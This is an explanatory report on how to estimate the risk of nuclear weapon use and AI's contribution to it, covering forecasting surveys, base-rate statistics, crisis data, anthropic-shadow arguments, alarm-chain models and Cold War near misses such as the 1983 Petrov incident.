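# Estimating the risk of nuclear weapon use and the share of it due to AI

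## What has to be estimated

The United States is the only state to have used nuclear weapons in war, bombing Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Nine states now hold such weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Scholars, officials and professional forecasters have tried for decades to estimate the chance that someone will use one again. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to the systems that detect attacks, advise commanders and guide weapons, which raises the further question of whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, and by how much.

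Judging how likely nuclear use is, and how much of that risk is due to AI, requires two estimates. The first is the probability that a specified event happens within a specified period. The second is the difference between that probability and what it would be without the AI systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear use next year is 0.5% and would be 0.4% without AI. The excess risk is then 0.1 percentage points, and the share attributable to AI is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or a fifth. If the chance without AI were 0.6%, AI would be reducing the risk of nuclear use, and the excess risk would be negative. Nobody can observe the world without AI, and the second estimate depends heavily on which systems are assumed to be absent.

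The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study ordered by the US Congress, breaks "risk" into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. An estimate of "5%" on its own gives only the likelihood. The study's committee was wary of overall figures for nuclear war because direct evidence is scarce, adversaries adapt, and estimates often have to rely on expert opinion alone. It saw more promise in narrower and comparative questions. The question of how much of the risk is due to AI is comparative but broad.

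### Which event

Published figures on "nuclear risk" refer to at least four different events. The broadest is hostile nuclear use, which means any detonation of a nuclear weapon against an adversary. This excludes tests but includes a single weapon detonated over an empty stretch of battlefield. In an exchange between nuclear states, two nuclear-armed sides both fire nuclear weapons. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports the largest expert survey on the subject, defines a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The fourth event is human extinction, for which forecasters often use a stand-in such as a world population below 5,000.

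The differences in probability between these events are easiest to see when the same people have forecast several of them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Their median answers for the period to 2030 were as follows.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters' median | Number answering |
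|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in a single event | 4% | 37 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally | 2.7% | 33 |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.5% | 88 |
| Nuclear weapons reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.001% | 88 |

(The 2.7% is what remains after the median of 97.3% for "this will not occur". It covers one-sided use as well as an exchange.)

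The figures fall by a factor of 4,000 from top to bottom. The labels add to the confusion, because two forecasts of "nuclear catastrophe" may refer to very different events. The tournament also had a "catastrophe" question, but its threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, about eighty times the threshold in the survey by Williams and colleagues.

Nor can one convert a figure for one event into a figure for another with a standard multiplier. The relation is

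P(catastrophe) = P(use) × P(catastrophe, given use),

and the last term depends on matters that have little bearing on whether anyone fires a first weapon: whether the victim can retaliate, how many weapons follow, whether they fall on cities. Dividing 0.5% by 4% suggests that the superforecasters saw roughly a one-in-eight chance that a deadly use would grow into the death of a tenth of humanity. That is rough, since the same people did not answer both questions. The scenario that tournament participants mentioned most was Russian use after a defeat in Ukraine or a threat to the Russian regime. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to fire back, so such an attack would be hostile use and could still end without an exchange or a catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain for a war between two nuclear-armed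 states: leaders may fail to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, and may then fail separately to keep a limited nuclear war from becoming an all-out one.

Extinction forecasts are even further removed from the risk of nuclear use, because they depend on nuclear winter, the hypothesis that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. For the period to 2100, the tournament's nuclear experts put the probability of a catastrophe at twice the superforecasters' figure (8% against 4%), but the probability of extinction at more than seven times theirs (0.55% against 0.074%). The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. If so, an extinction forecast is a poor guide to how likely the forecaster thinks war is.

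AI's share of the risk can differ by event for the same reason. An AI system that filters out false alarms would lower the chance of any nuclear use. One that speeds up retaliation once a war has begun might leave that chance unchanged but raise the chance that one explosion becomes hundreds.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate use

A detonation can also come about by different routes. The 2024 survey adopted the distinctions that *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) drew between them.

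*Accidental use* happens when safeguards fail and a weapon goes off without direction from leaders. An example would be an electrical fault that launches a missile at a foreign city. Barrett and colleagues also classify unauthorised launches as accidental use. A warhead that explodes in its own bunker is an accidental detonation but not hostile use, because it doesn't strike an adversary.

*Inadvertent use* happens when leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. For example, someone could load a training tape at the wrong time, so that warning screens show incoming missiles and the president orders a launch. Training tapes have caused false alarms, but none led to a launch.

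*Deliberate use* is a nuclear attack that a government decides on based on accurate information. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cases so far. Another example would be a government using nuclear weapons against an advancing army to escape defeat in a conventional war.

Experts do not expect these kinds of use to lead to catastrophe equally often. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert would quadruple their forecast of a catastrophe on learning that a deliberate detonation was going to happen by 2030, triple it for an inadvertent detonation, and leave it unchanged for an accidental one. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their forecast for an accidental detonation, reasoning that it might frighten governments into reducing the danger. So a technology that made accidental detonations more likely and changed nothing else could raise the risk of a detonation while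 hardly changing the risk of a catastrophe.

These categories overlap. For example, a state that strikes first because it wrongly believes an attack is coming tomorrow falls somewhere between inadvertent and deliberate use, because it has made a mistake but does not think it is already under attack. The National Academies committee divided the routes to nuclear war more finely, into seven classes that it noted also overlap: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (a third party sets two others fighting), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. The coarser division has the practical advantage that people have used it to make forecasts.

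The word "inadvertent" needs care because inadvertent escalation can lead to deliberate nuclear use. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing in 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), follow a common usage in which "inadvertent escalation" means that a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. For example, a state's conventional air raid might happen to destroy missiles that carry nuclear warheads, and the rival, knowing what it has lost, might deliberately respond with a nuclear weapon.

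### Warning, launch and retaliation

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), it requires forces that can strike under any circumstances. A few terms for how states try to meet this requirement recur in arguments about AI and nuclear risk.

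Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities and equipment used to warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. American NC3 has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

Early warning is the part of NC3 that looks for incoming weapons. Satellites pick up the hot exhaust of a missile launch, and radars track missiles in flight. Operators compare the two because sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

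Launch on warning means firing back based on those signals, before the incoming warheads land. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Barrett and colleagues use the term only for a launch based on one type of sensor, either satellite or radar, and use "launch under attack" when both types must indicate an attack. Waiting for both rules out more false alarms but leaves less time to decide. The broader sense, which covers both postures, is sufficient for most purposes.

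The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *A Starter Glossary of Nuclear Terms* defines a second-strike capability as an arsenal able to survive an attack and then respond with devastating force. Submarines hidden at sea are the usual means. A state that trusts its second strike can wait to see whether a warning is real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* reports that defenders of the present American posture make this argument, saying that the forces can absorb a first strike and that no rule obliges a president to launch on a warning. Critics answer that a president still has the option to do so, and that one person with minutes to decide may well miscalculate.

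### From a cumulative probability to an annual rate

Forecasters usually give the probability of an event over some period, and the periods vary, so comparison needs a common unit. The annual rate r is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − r)^T. That must equal 1 − P, where P is the probability over the whole period. Solving for r gives

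r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

In the 2024 survey, the median expert put a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. From spring 2024 to the start of 2045 is about 20.7 years. Hence

- experts: 1 − 0.95^(1/20.7) ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25% a year;
- superforecasters: 1 − 0.99^(1/20.7) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05% a year.

Dividing P by T gives a figure close to the formula's when P is small (5% over 20.7 years gives 0.24% a year), but the underestimate grows with P. A 1997 forecast of a 29% chance of nuclear use within 50 years is equivalent to 0.68% a year by the formula and 0.58% by division.

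Small annual risks add up over a lifetime. At 1% a year, the probability of nuclear war within 85 years is 1 − 0.99^85, or about 57%, so a child born today would have a less than even chance of living a whole life without one. The example comes from Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer who has long worked on the risk of nuclear war. He would accept a risk of one in 100 million a year, which is comparable to the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact. Because these two rates are so far apart, he argues, an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is still useful.

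The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate plainly varies, and forecasters don't believe it is constant either. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people were 1.5% by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2030. That is about 0.7% a year from the tournament's close in October 2022 to the end of 2024, and a little over 0.4% a year afterwards. One team reported that some forecasters spread the risk evenly over time, while others thought the months just ahead were unusually dangerous. An annual rate derived from a twenty-year forecast is best read as an average, and it may be far too low for a year with a serious crisis.

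### What counts as AI

The term "AI" covers software of very different ages. The oldest kind is rule-based automation, in which engineers specify in advance how the machine responds to each input. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes automated displays of missile and space events at American warning centres, where staff confirm the events by voice with the sensor sites. Machine learning replaces many of the rules with patterns that a program extracts from examples, such as thousands of labelled satellite images. The program's operators often cannot say exactly why it flagged a particular truck. Language models are machine-learning systems trained on huge quantities of text, and they can summarise intelligence reports or propose courses of action.

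All of these count as AI systems here, so it is essential to say which kind is meant. Removing every automated rule would take away equipment that warning centres have long relied on, while removing language models would undo only a few years of change.

SIPRI distinguishes between AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and in military systems with no nuclear role. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously, is an example of the second category. Systems with no nuclear role belong in the estimate because conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, bases and missiles, so an attack on one can be mistaken for an attack on the other.

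Once the event is defined, the first step is to estimate a baseline, the annual rate before any adjustment for AI, from history, near misses and forecasts. The second is to define the world without AI. The analyst then traces how AI changes each route to nuclear use, weighs the evidence on the size of each change, and combines the parts. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) stresses that a reliable analysis needs a description of the routes that is complete at least in principle. If a route is left off the list, the total omits its risk, however large.

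## What eight decades without nuclear use can and cannot show

The plainest evidence for a baseline is that nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years between the bombing of Nagasaki and August 2026. Few people would conclude from this record that the annual rate is zero, so the important question is how far above zero it could plausibly be.

### Three figures from one record

The usual starting point is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It begins with a prior, meaning a spread of belief over the possible rates before any data come in. Laplace's prior gives every rate between 0 and 100% a year equal weight. If the true rate were r, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be (1 − r)^81. Weighting each rate by that chance and taking the average gives

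∫ r(1 − r)^81 dr ÷ ∫ (1 − r)^81 dr = 1/83 ≈ 1.2% a year.

The rule gives (X + 1)/(n + 2) after X events in n years, as if the analyst had added two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2016) gives the formula for a wider family of priors. With two possible outcomes, it is (X + a)/(n + a + b), where a and b are the numbers of imaginary years with and without the event. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, sets both at one half. It puts more weight on rates close to zero, which lowers the estimate to 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year.

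The factor of two between these estimates comes entirely from their priors. Because X is zero, the numerator is just a, which the prior sets. More years without nuclear use would shrink both estimates, but after a thousand such years, Laplace's rule would still give about twice the Jeffreys figure. If nuclear attacks had occurred in ten different years, the two estimates would differ by only a few per cent.

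We can set a limit on the annual rate of nuclear use without choosing a prior, by finding how high the rate could be before 81 years without use became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, solving (1 − r)^81 = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3.6% a year as an upper bound, rather than a best estimate. We can't get a similar lower bound from the record. Eighty-one years without use would be almost certain at a rate of one in a million a year, but also 92% likely at one in a thousand, so the record is little help in choosing between them.

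The figures above exclude 1945. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019) included it and counted one wartime use in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. If we add 1945 to the present record and count both bombs as one use, the figures change as follows.

| Method | 81 years, no use | 1945 plus 81 years, one use |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 1.8% |
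| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 5.7% |

In her analysis for Rethink Priorities, Luisa Rodriguez advised against relying heavily on the simple frequency, mainly because the United States had a monopoly in 1945 and did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. That is a good reason to doubt that 1945 is informative about a confrontation between Washington and Moscow. It is less convincing for an attack on a country without nuclear weapons, where the attacker still has less to fear from retaliation. Excluding 1945 also biases the estimate downward, because an analyst who starts the count just after Nagasaki has chosen the starting point by looking at the outcome.

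### Counting crises or wars instead of years

Years are a poor unit for measuring the risk of nuclear use if that risk is concentrated in short periods. Most accounts of how nuclear war might start begin with a confrontation, so it may make more sense to ask how often crises between nuclear-armed states end in nuclear use. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional threats between nuclear powers, draws on the Berlin crises, the Cuban missile crisis, and the Kargil War and 2001–02 standoff between India and Pakistan. During the Cuban crisis, the Kennedy administration imposed a naval quarantine and threatened an airstrike and an invasion.

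For *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig compiled a data set of such crises containing 52 "dyads", or pairs of opposing states. According to South Asian Voices, a publication on the region's security, these pairs come from 20 separate crises between 1945 and 2001, four of them in South Asia. None ended in nuclear use, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of use of 1/22, or 4.5%, per crisis. The Jeffreys prior gives 2.4%, and the 95% upper bound is 14%.

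The estimate depends on what counts as one crisis. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, describe Kroenig's data as 26 disputes, presumably because they count each pair of states once and he counts it twice, once from each side. Laplace's rule gives a risk of 3.6% per dispute with 26 cases and 1.9% with 52.

Yet the annual rate barely changes. Twenty crises in 57 years is 0.35 a year, and 0.35 × 4.5% is about 1.6% a year. The 26 disputes also give 1.6%, and the 52 pairs give 1.7%. The results are similar because n crises in T years give an annual rate of (n/T) × 1/(n + 2), which is close to 1/T for any large n. They are higher than 1.2% only because Kroenig's count stops in 2001 and so covers fewer years without nuclear use. If crises had continued at the same pace until 2026, there would have been about 28, and the annual rate would be 1.2%.

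So counting crises redistributes the risk between years but leaves the average unchanged. At 4.5% per crisis, a year with two crises has a risk of about 9%, and a year with none has no risk. The zero is not quite right, because an accidental launch could happen in a calm year. The method is useful when an analyst has reason to expect more or fewer crises than in the past.

It also has its own problems. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists the choice of cases and selection effects among the difficulties of studying them. Leaders who think a confrontation may turn nuclear have a reason to back away early. If they do, the crises in the data are disproportionately ones that somebody judged survivable, and a future crisis that leaders blunder into might be worse. The list of past crises isn't settled either. International Crisis Behavior's *Version 16* (2025), the latest edition of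 the database from which Kroenig drew his cases, includes changes to the coding of earlier crises.

Wars are a narrower class, and Laplace's rule works badly for narrow classes because they contain few cases. If, for illustration, nuclear-armed states have fought 15 interstate wars since 1945, including Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands and Ukraine, the rule gives a 1/17, or 6%, chance of nuclear use per war. But in nearly all of those wars only one side had nuclear weapons. Very few wars have been fought between two nuclear-armed sides, and if Kargil is counted as the only one, the rule gives 1/3. That figure isn't credible, because it mostly reflects the prior, which gives 1/2 before any wars are counted.

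### A rate that does not stay constant

All of these formulas assume that the rate is constant and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. If the rate varies, the chance of no nuclear use is the product of (1 − r) over all the years, which can be the same for very different histories. For example, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is about 61% whether the risk is 0.6% every year or 10% in each of four years and 0.1% in the other 77. The record therefore constrains estimates of the total risk since 1945 but gives almost no information about how that risk was spread over the years.

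There are good reasons to think the rate has changed. One state had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, so the number of pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war has grown from none to 36. If risk grows with the number of pairs, the early decades were safer than an average suggests and the present is more dangerous. As a rough illustration, counting each state as nuclear-armed from its first test, and Israel from 1967, gives about 1,600 pair-years without nuclear use. Applying Laplace's rule to these pair-years and multiplying by today's 36 pairs gives a risk of 2.2% a year, almost double the simple figure.

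That calculation gives Britain and France the same chance of attacking each other as India and Pakistan. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects to the same approach in the study of conventional war. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and pairs do not produce wars independently or with equal probability. Dividing by pairs will therefore make a trend towards peace appear even when the number of wars per year has not changed.

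Changes in arsenals can affect the risk of nuclear use in opposite ways. The United States and the Soviet Union both acquired second-strike forces, which gave each less reason to strike first. However, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) finds that several measures of a stable nuclear balance are associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. This is the "stability-instability paradox", in which states that feel safe from nuclear attack may be more willing to fight with other weapons. A more stable balance could therefore lead to more wars, each less likely to turn nuclear, and so could either raise or lower the annual rate of nuclear use. A shift in doctrine towards or away from launch on warning would also change the rate.

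The assumption that each year is independent is just as doubtful. More than half of the 81 years belong to the Cold War, a single rivalry between two blocs that happened to end without nuclear use. Those forty-odd years can't be counted as separate trials of deterrence, and they are weak evidence about North Korea. Crises also cluster, and governments learn from them, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

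Perceived risk can jump within months. In late October 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, the prediction market Hypermind put the chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in the following two months at 11%, according to a list of forecasts in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). A constant risk of 1.2% a year would imply 0.2% over two months. The forecasters may have greatly overestimated the risk, but the absence of a detonation is only weak evidence that they did.

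Assuming a constant rate can produce badly wrong estimates. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, gives the example of American presidents. None had been assassinated by 1864, some 75 years after the first took office. Three of the ten who served between 1865 and 1901 were then assassinated, but only one was in the century after that. Applying this section's methods to the record of 1864 gives an annual probability of 1.3% by Laplace's rule, with a 95% upper bound of 3.9%. The actual frequency over the next 37 years was 8% a year. A forecaster in 1902 would have overestimated the risk, since by White's reckoning the previous forty years pointed to five assassinations in the twentieth century.

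*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of accidents at nuclear power stations, finds that the rate of events per facility fell over time, so a running average overstates the recent rate. Likewise, the 81-year average for nuclear war is too high for today if the danger fell after 1991 and has stayed low, but it may be too low if the danger has risen since. The number of nuclear attacks has been zero throughout, so we can't tell from the count which of these happened.

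### Lessons from war and terrorism

There is much more data on conventional war, but scholars still disagree about whether the period since 1945 has been unusually peaceful. Clauset tested a model that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century. In this model, wars begin at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a power law, so small wars are common and a few are enormously larger than the rest. Both parts of the model fitted the data on 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003.

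He then looked at large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. This drop could be due to chance. When he simulated histories in which nothing had changed, 62% contained a stretch at least that long with as few large wars. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from luck by the usual statistical standard.

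*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports a similar conclusion from Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who found that the gaps between major wars are so long that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. Others disagree. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that put a possible break in the pattern around 1950 or 1965, though one of them also found candidates in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. Clauset does not rule out a change but argues that it can't have been dramatic if there was one. If five large wars in 64 years are too few to establish that the world became more peaceful, an absence of nuclear attacks over a slightly longer period is weak evidence that deterrence has made such attacks very rare.

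Clauset's model implies a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) about once every 161 years, or 0.6% a year. That toll is not far from the 10 million deaths that define a nuclear catastrophe, but the 0.6% figure is a weak basis for estimating the risk of one. The model's curve describes wars that states fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons, and estimates are least reliable at the far end of such a curve, its "tail".

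Research on terrorism shows how unreliable such estimates are. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack the size of 11 September 2001 had been over the 40 years from 1968, given all the other attacks. From a record of 13,274 deadly events, they removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people in their data, and fitted several kinds of curve to repeated random resamples of the rest. They then used each fitted curve to compute the chance of at least one attack that large. The next largest attack had killed about 500 people, so the answer depended on how each curve continued beyond the data.

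The log-normal curve gave 11%, the stretched exponential 19%, and the power law 30%, or 35% when they also estimated where the tail begins. Statistical tests could not show which curve was right. Their forecasts for 2012–2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve and the assumed number of attacks per year.

Their critics found further weaknesses. Mohler (2013) looked at attacks with explosives, for which the original estimate was 37%. Fitting a separate curve to the 43 deadliest lowered the estimate to about 4%, although he conceded that 43 events may be too few. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data with a known right answer. A 90% confidence interval should contain the right answer 90% of the time, but in two of their six set-ups it did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

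Even with thirteen thousand events to work from, estimates differed threefold about the past and more than twentyfold about the next decade. There have been no nuclear attacks since 1945 to fit a curve to, so a precise figure for the chance that one detonation grows into a catastrophe cannot have come from the frequency of past attacks.

### Could survivors have seen a different record?

Some philosophers and risk analysts argue that records of this kind are biased in any case, because nobody is left to record a catastrophe that kills everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, named the bias and gave a simple model of it. Let P be the true probability that a certain catastrophe happens during some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. The people who look back afterwards live either in a world where it did not happen (probability 1 − P) or in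 one where it did and they survived (probability PQ). Among those who can look back at all, the proportion who find the catastrophe in their past is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. Survivors who judged by their own past would therefore understate the event's 50% probability by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They were considering natural hazards, mainly asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, and they note that deep history is generally of little use for man-made ones.

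Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. He holds that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence. Survival is then some evidence of safety, since it is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one.

The two sides disagree about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Suppose that P is either 0.5 (a dangerous world) or 0.05 (a safe one), that Q is 0.1, and that the record contains no catastrophe. Someone who takes survival for granted compares the chance of a clean record among survivors, which is 99.5% in the safe world and 91% in the dangerous one. The record then favours safety by only 1.09 to 1. But survival itself had a probability of 95.5% in the safe world and 55% in the dangerous one, which favours safety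 by 1.74 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.9 to 1, the same result as comparing 0.95 with 0.5 and making no adjustment for survival. Thomas's position seems stronger, since the argument for a shadow leaves out something that everyone knows.

Who is right hardly matters for a baseline of hostile nuclear use, though. Almost everyone expects humanity to survive a single detonation, and most would expect it to survive a large nuclear war. The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament imply roughly one chance in 4,000 that a deadly nuclear attack would lead to near-extinction. With Q that close to 1, even a 50% chance of nuclear use since 1945 would bias the estimate by only about a hundredth of one per cent. People could have observed a nuclear attack in 1962 or 1983, but none occurred. The anthropic shadow could matter a great deal for the narrower question of how likely an extinction-level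 war was.

### How long it would take to detect a change

Suppose that AI has doubled the annual rate of nuclear use from 1% to 2%. This would be an enormous effect, and one might hope to see it in the record. Each peaceful year is slightly more likely at the lower rate, by a factor of 0.99/0.98. Someone who starts out undecided between the two rates will favour 1% by odds of 10 to 1 after T peaceful years, where

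(0.99/0.98)^T = 10, so T = ln 10 ÷ ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 227 years.

The 81 years without nuclear use since Nagasaki give odds of only 2.3 to 1. Roughly five years of AI in military use would give odds of 1.05 to 1, which is barely better than even.

The required time depends mainly on the difference between the two rates, and smaller differences would take too long to detect in practice. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.4%, as in the example at the start, would take about 2,300 years without nuclear use. Ruling out even a rise from 1% to 10% at the same odds would take 24 years.

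A nuclear attack would not settle the annual risk either. An attack next year would be twice as likely if the risk were 2% as if it were 1%, so it would shift the odds between those two estimates by a factor of two. Investigators might learn a good deal about what caused the attack, but not about how often to expect one. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that reliably estimating or comparing rare probabilities requires a sufficient expected number of occurrences, however many years that takes. With a uniform prior, 16 expected occurrences, or 1,600 years at a risk of 1% a year, are enough to guarantee at least an even chance of an estimate within 50% of the truth.

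Even a visible change in the frequency of nuclear use would not show that AI caused it. Armed forces have been adopting AI in the same years in which Russia invaded Ukraine and China enlarged its arsenal, and a count of nuclear attacks cannot separate the effects of these developments. Evidence about AI's contribution has to come from studying incidents that stopped short of nuclear use and how particular AI systems could change a decision to launch.

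## Using near misses and accident models

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki, but false alarms and dangerous confrontations have been fairly common, and analysts can treat them as accidents that stopped partway. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row leave the chance of heads very uncertain, but we learn more if we see that the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling.

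He borrows the method from engineering and illustrates it with Concorde, which had a perfect safety record until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on runway debris, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the chance of the remaining steps, a fire and then a crash, from experience with other aircraft. In general,

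rate of use = rate of initiating events × P(first step) × P(second step, given the first) × …

Suppose a certain kind of false alarm happens twice a year, one in a hundred reaches the president, and a president would launch in response to one in fifty of those. The annual rate of launches caused by these false alarms is then 2 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If several chains of events can lead to nuclear use, the analyst adds up their rates.

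### From a sensor alarm to a launch order

The best-documented chain of events starts with a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues used unclassified accounts, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, to reconstruct the American procedure for handling alarms. Officials hold up to three conferences before a president decides whether to launch. The first two take place at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack.

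| Stage | What it takes to get there | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One sensor system indicates a possible attack | 43 to 255 a year in the United States, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second sensor system seems to confirm it | None or two a year in the United States, 1977–83 |
| Missile Attack Conference | NORAD has high confidence in the warning and briefs the president | None known in the United States; one rough equivalent in Russia, in 1995 |
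| Launch order | The president decides to fire before the warheads land | None |

An alarm can end at any of these stages. Operators may find an innocent explanation, NORAD may report low confidence (high confidence normally requires confirmation from more than one radar), or the president may choose to ride out the apparent attack. The annual figures add up to 999 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years, so about one alarm in 170 reached the second stage. NORAD has not published such figures since the mid-1980s.

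A false alarm can more easily be mistaken for an attack during a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a confrontation, intelligence may already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could supply the second sign. NORAD's concern that saboteurs might disable a sensor was also serious enough to justify counting an unexplained outage in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

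### Four incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface, not knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) describes a crew who were out of radio contact, in temperatures above 120°F (49°C), and believed they were under attack. The captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but other officers talked him out of it.

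No safeguard outside the submarine could have stopped him in time. But the story became public only in 2002, and its details vary. Hellman writes in one account that captains considered using the torpedoes, and in another that a captain ordered his crew to arm one. Lewis and Aghlani state in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) that all four submarines on the mission had authority to launch independently, but participants' recollections conflict on this point.

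The Soviet force in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, a possibility that Washington barely considered. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. This chain went no further because Kennedy chose a blockade instead and Moscow barred its commander in Cuba from using nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that Soviet forces would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against an invasion. Nobody can know whether the commander's officers would have obeyed the ban, but they had shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 27 October without the permission their orders required.

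On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a war-game scenario into the live warning computers. Common Dreams (2016), a progressive news site, reports that the Strategic Air Command scrambled its bombers before learning of the mistake, but other accounts mention fighters taking off and not bombers. The barrier that held was a direct check with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. Comparing the sensor reports on the screens would not have been enough, because a simulated attack can include simulated reports from every sensor. Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that led to a Missile Attack Conference, so this one apparently ended before the president had to make a decision.

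On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Sunlight had triggered the alarm. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further. Tegmark (2015) argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol and passed the warning on.

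It is less clear what would have happened next. Ground radars would have detected no missiles, so Soviet leaders would have had to trust the satellite warning over the radars or launch before the radar data arrived. Such a launch is harder to rule out for 1983 than for most years, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very poor.

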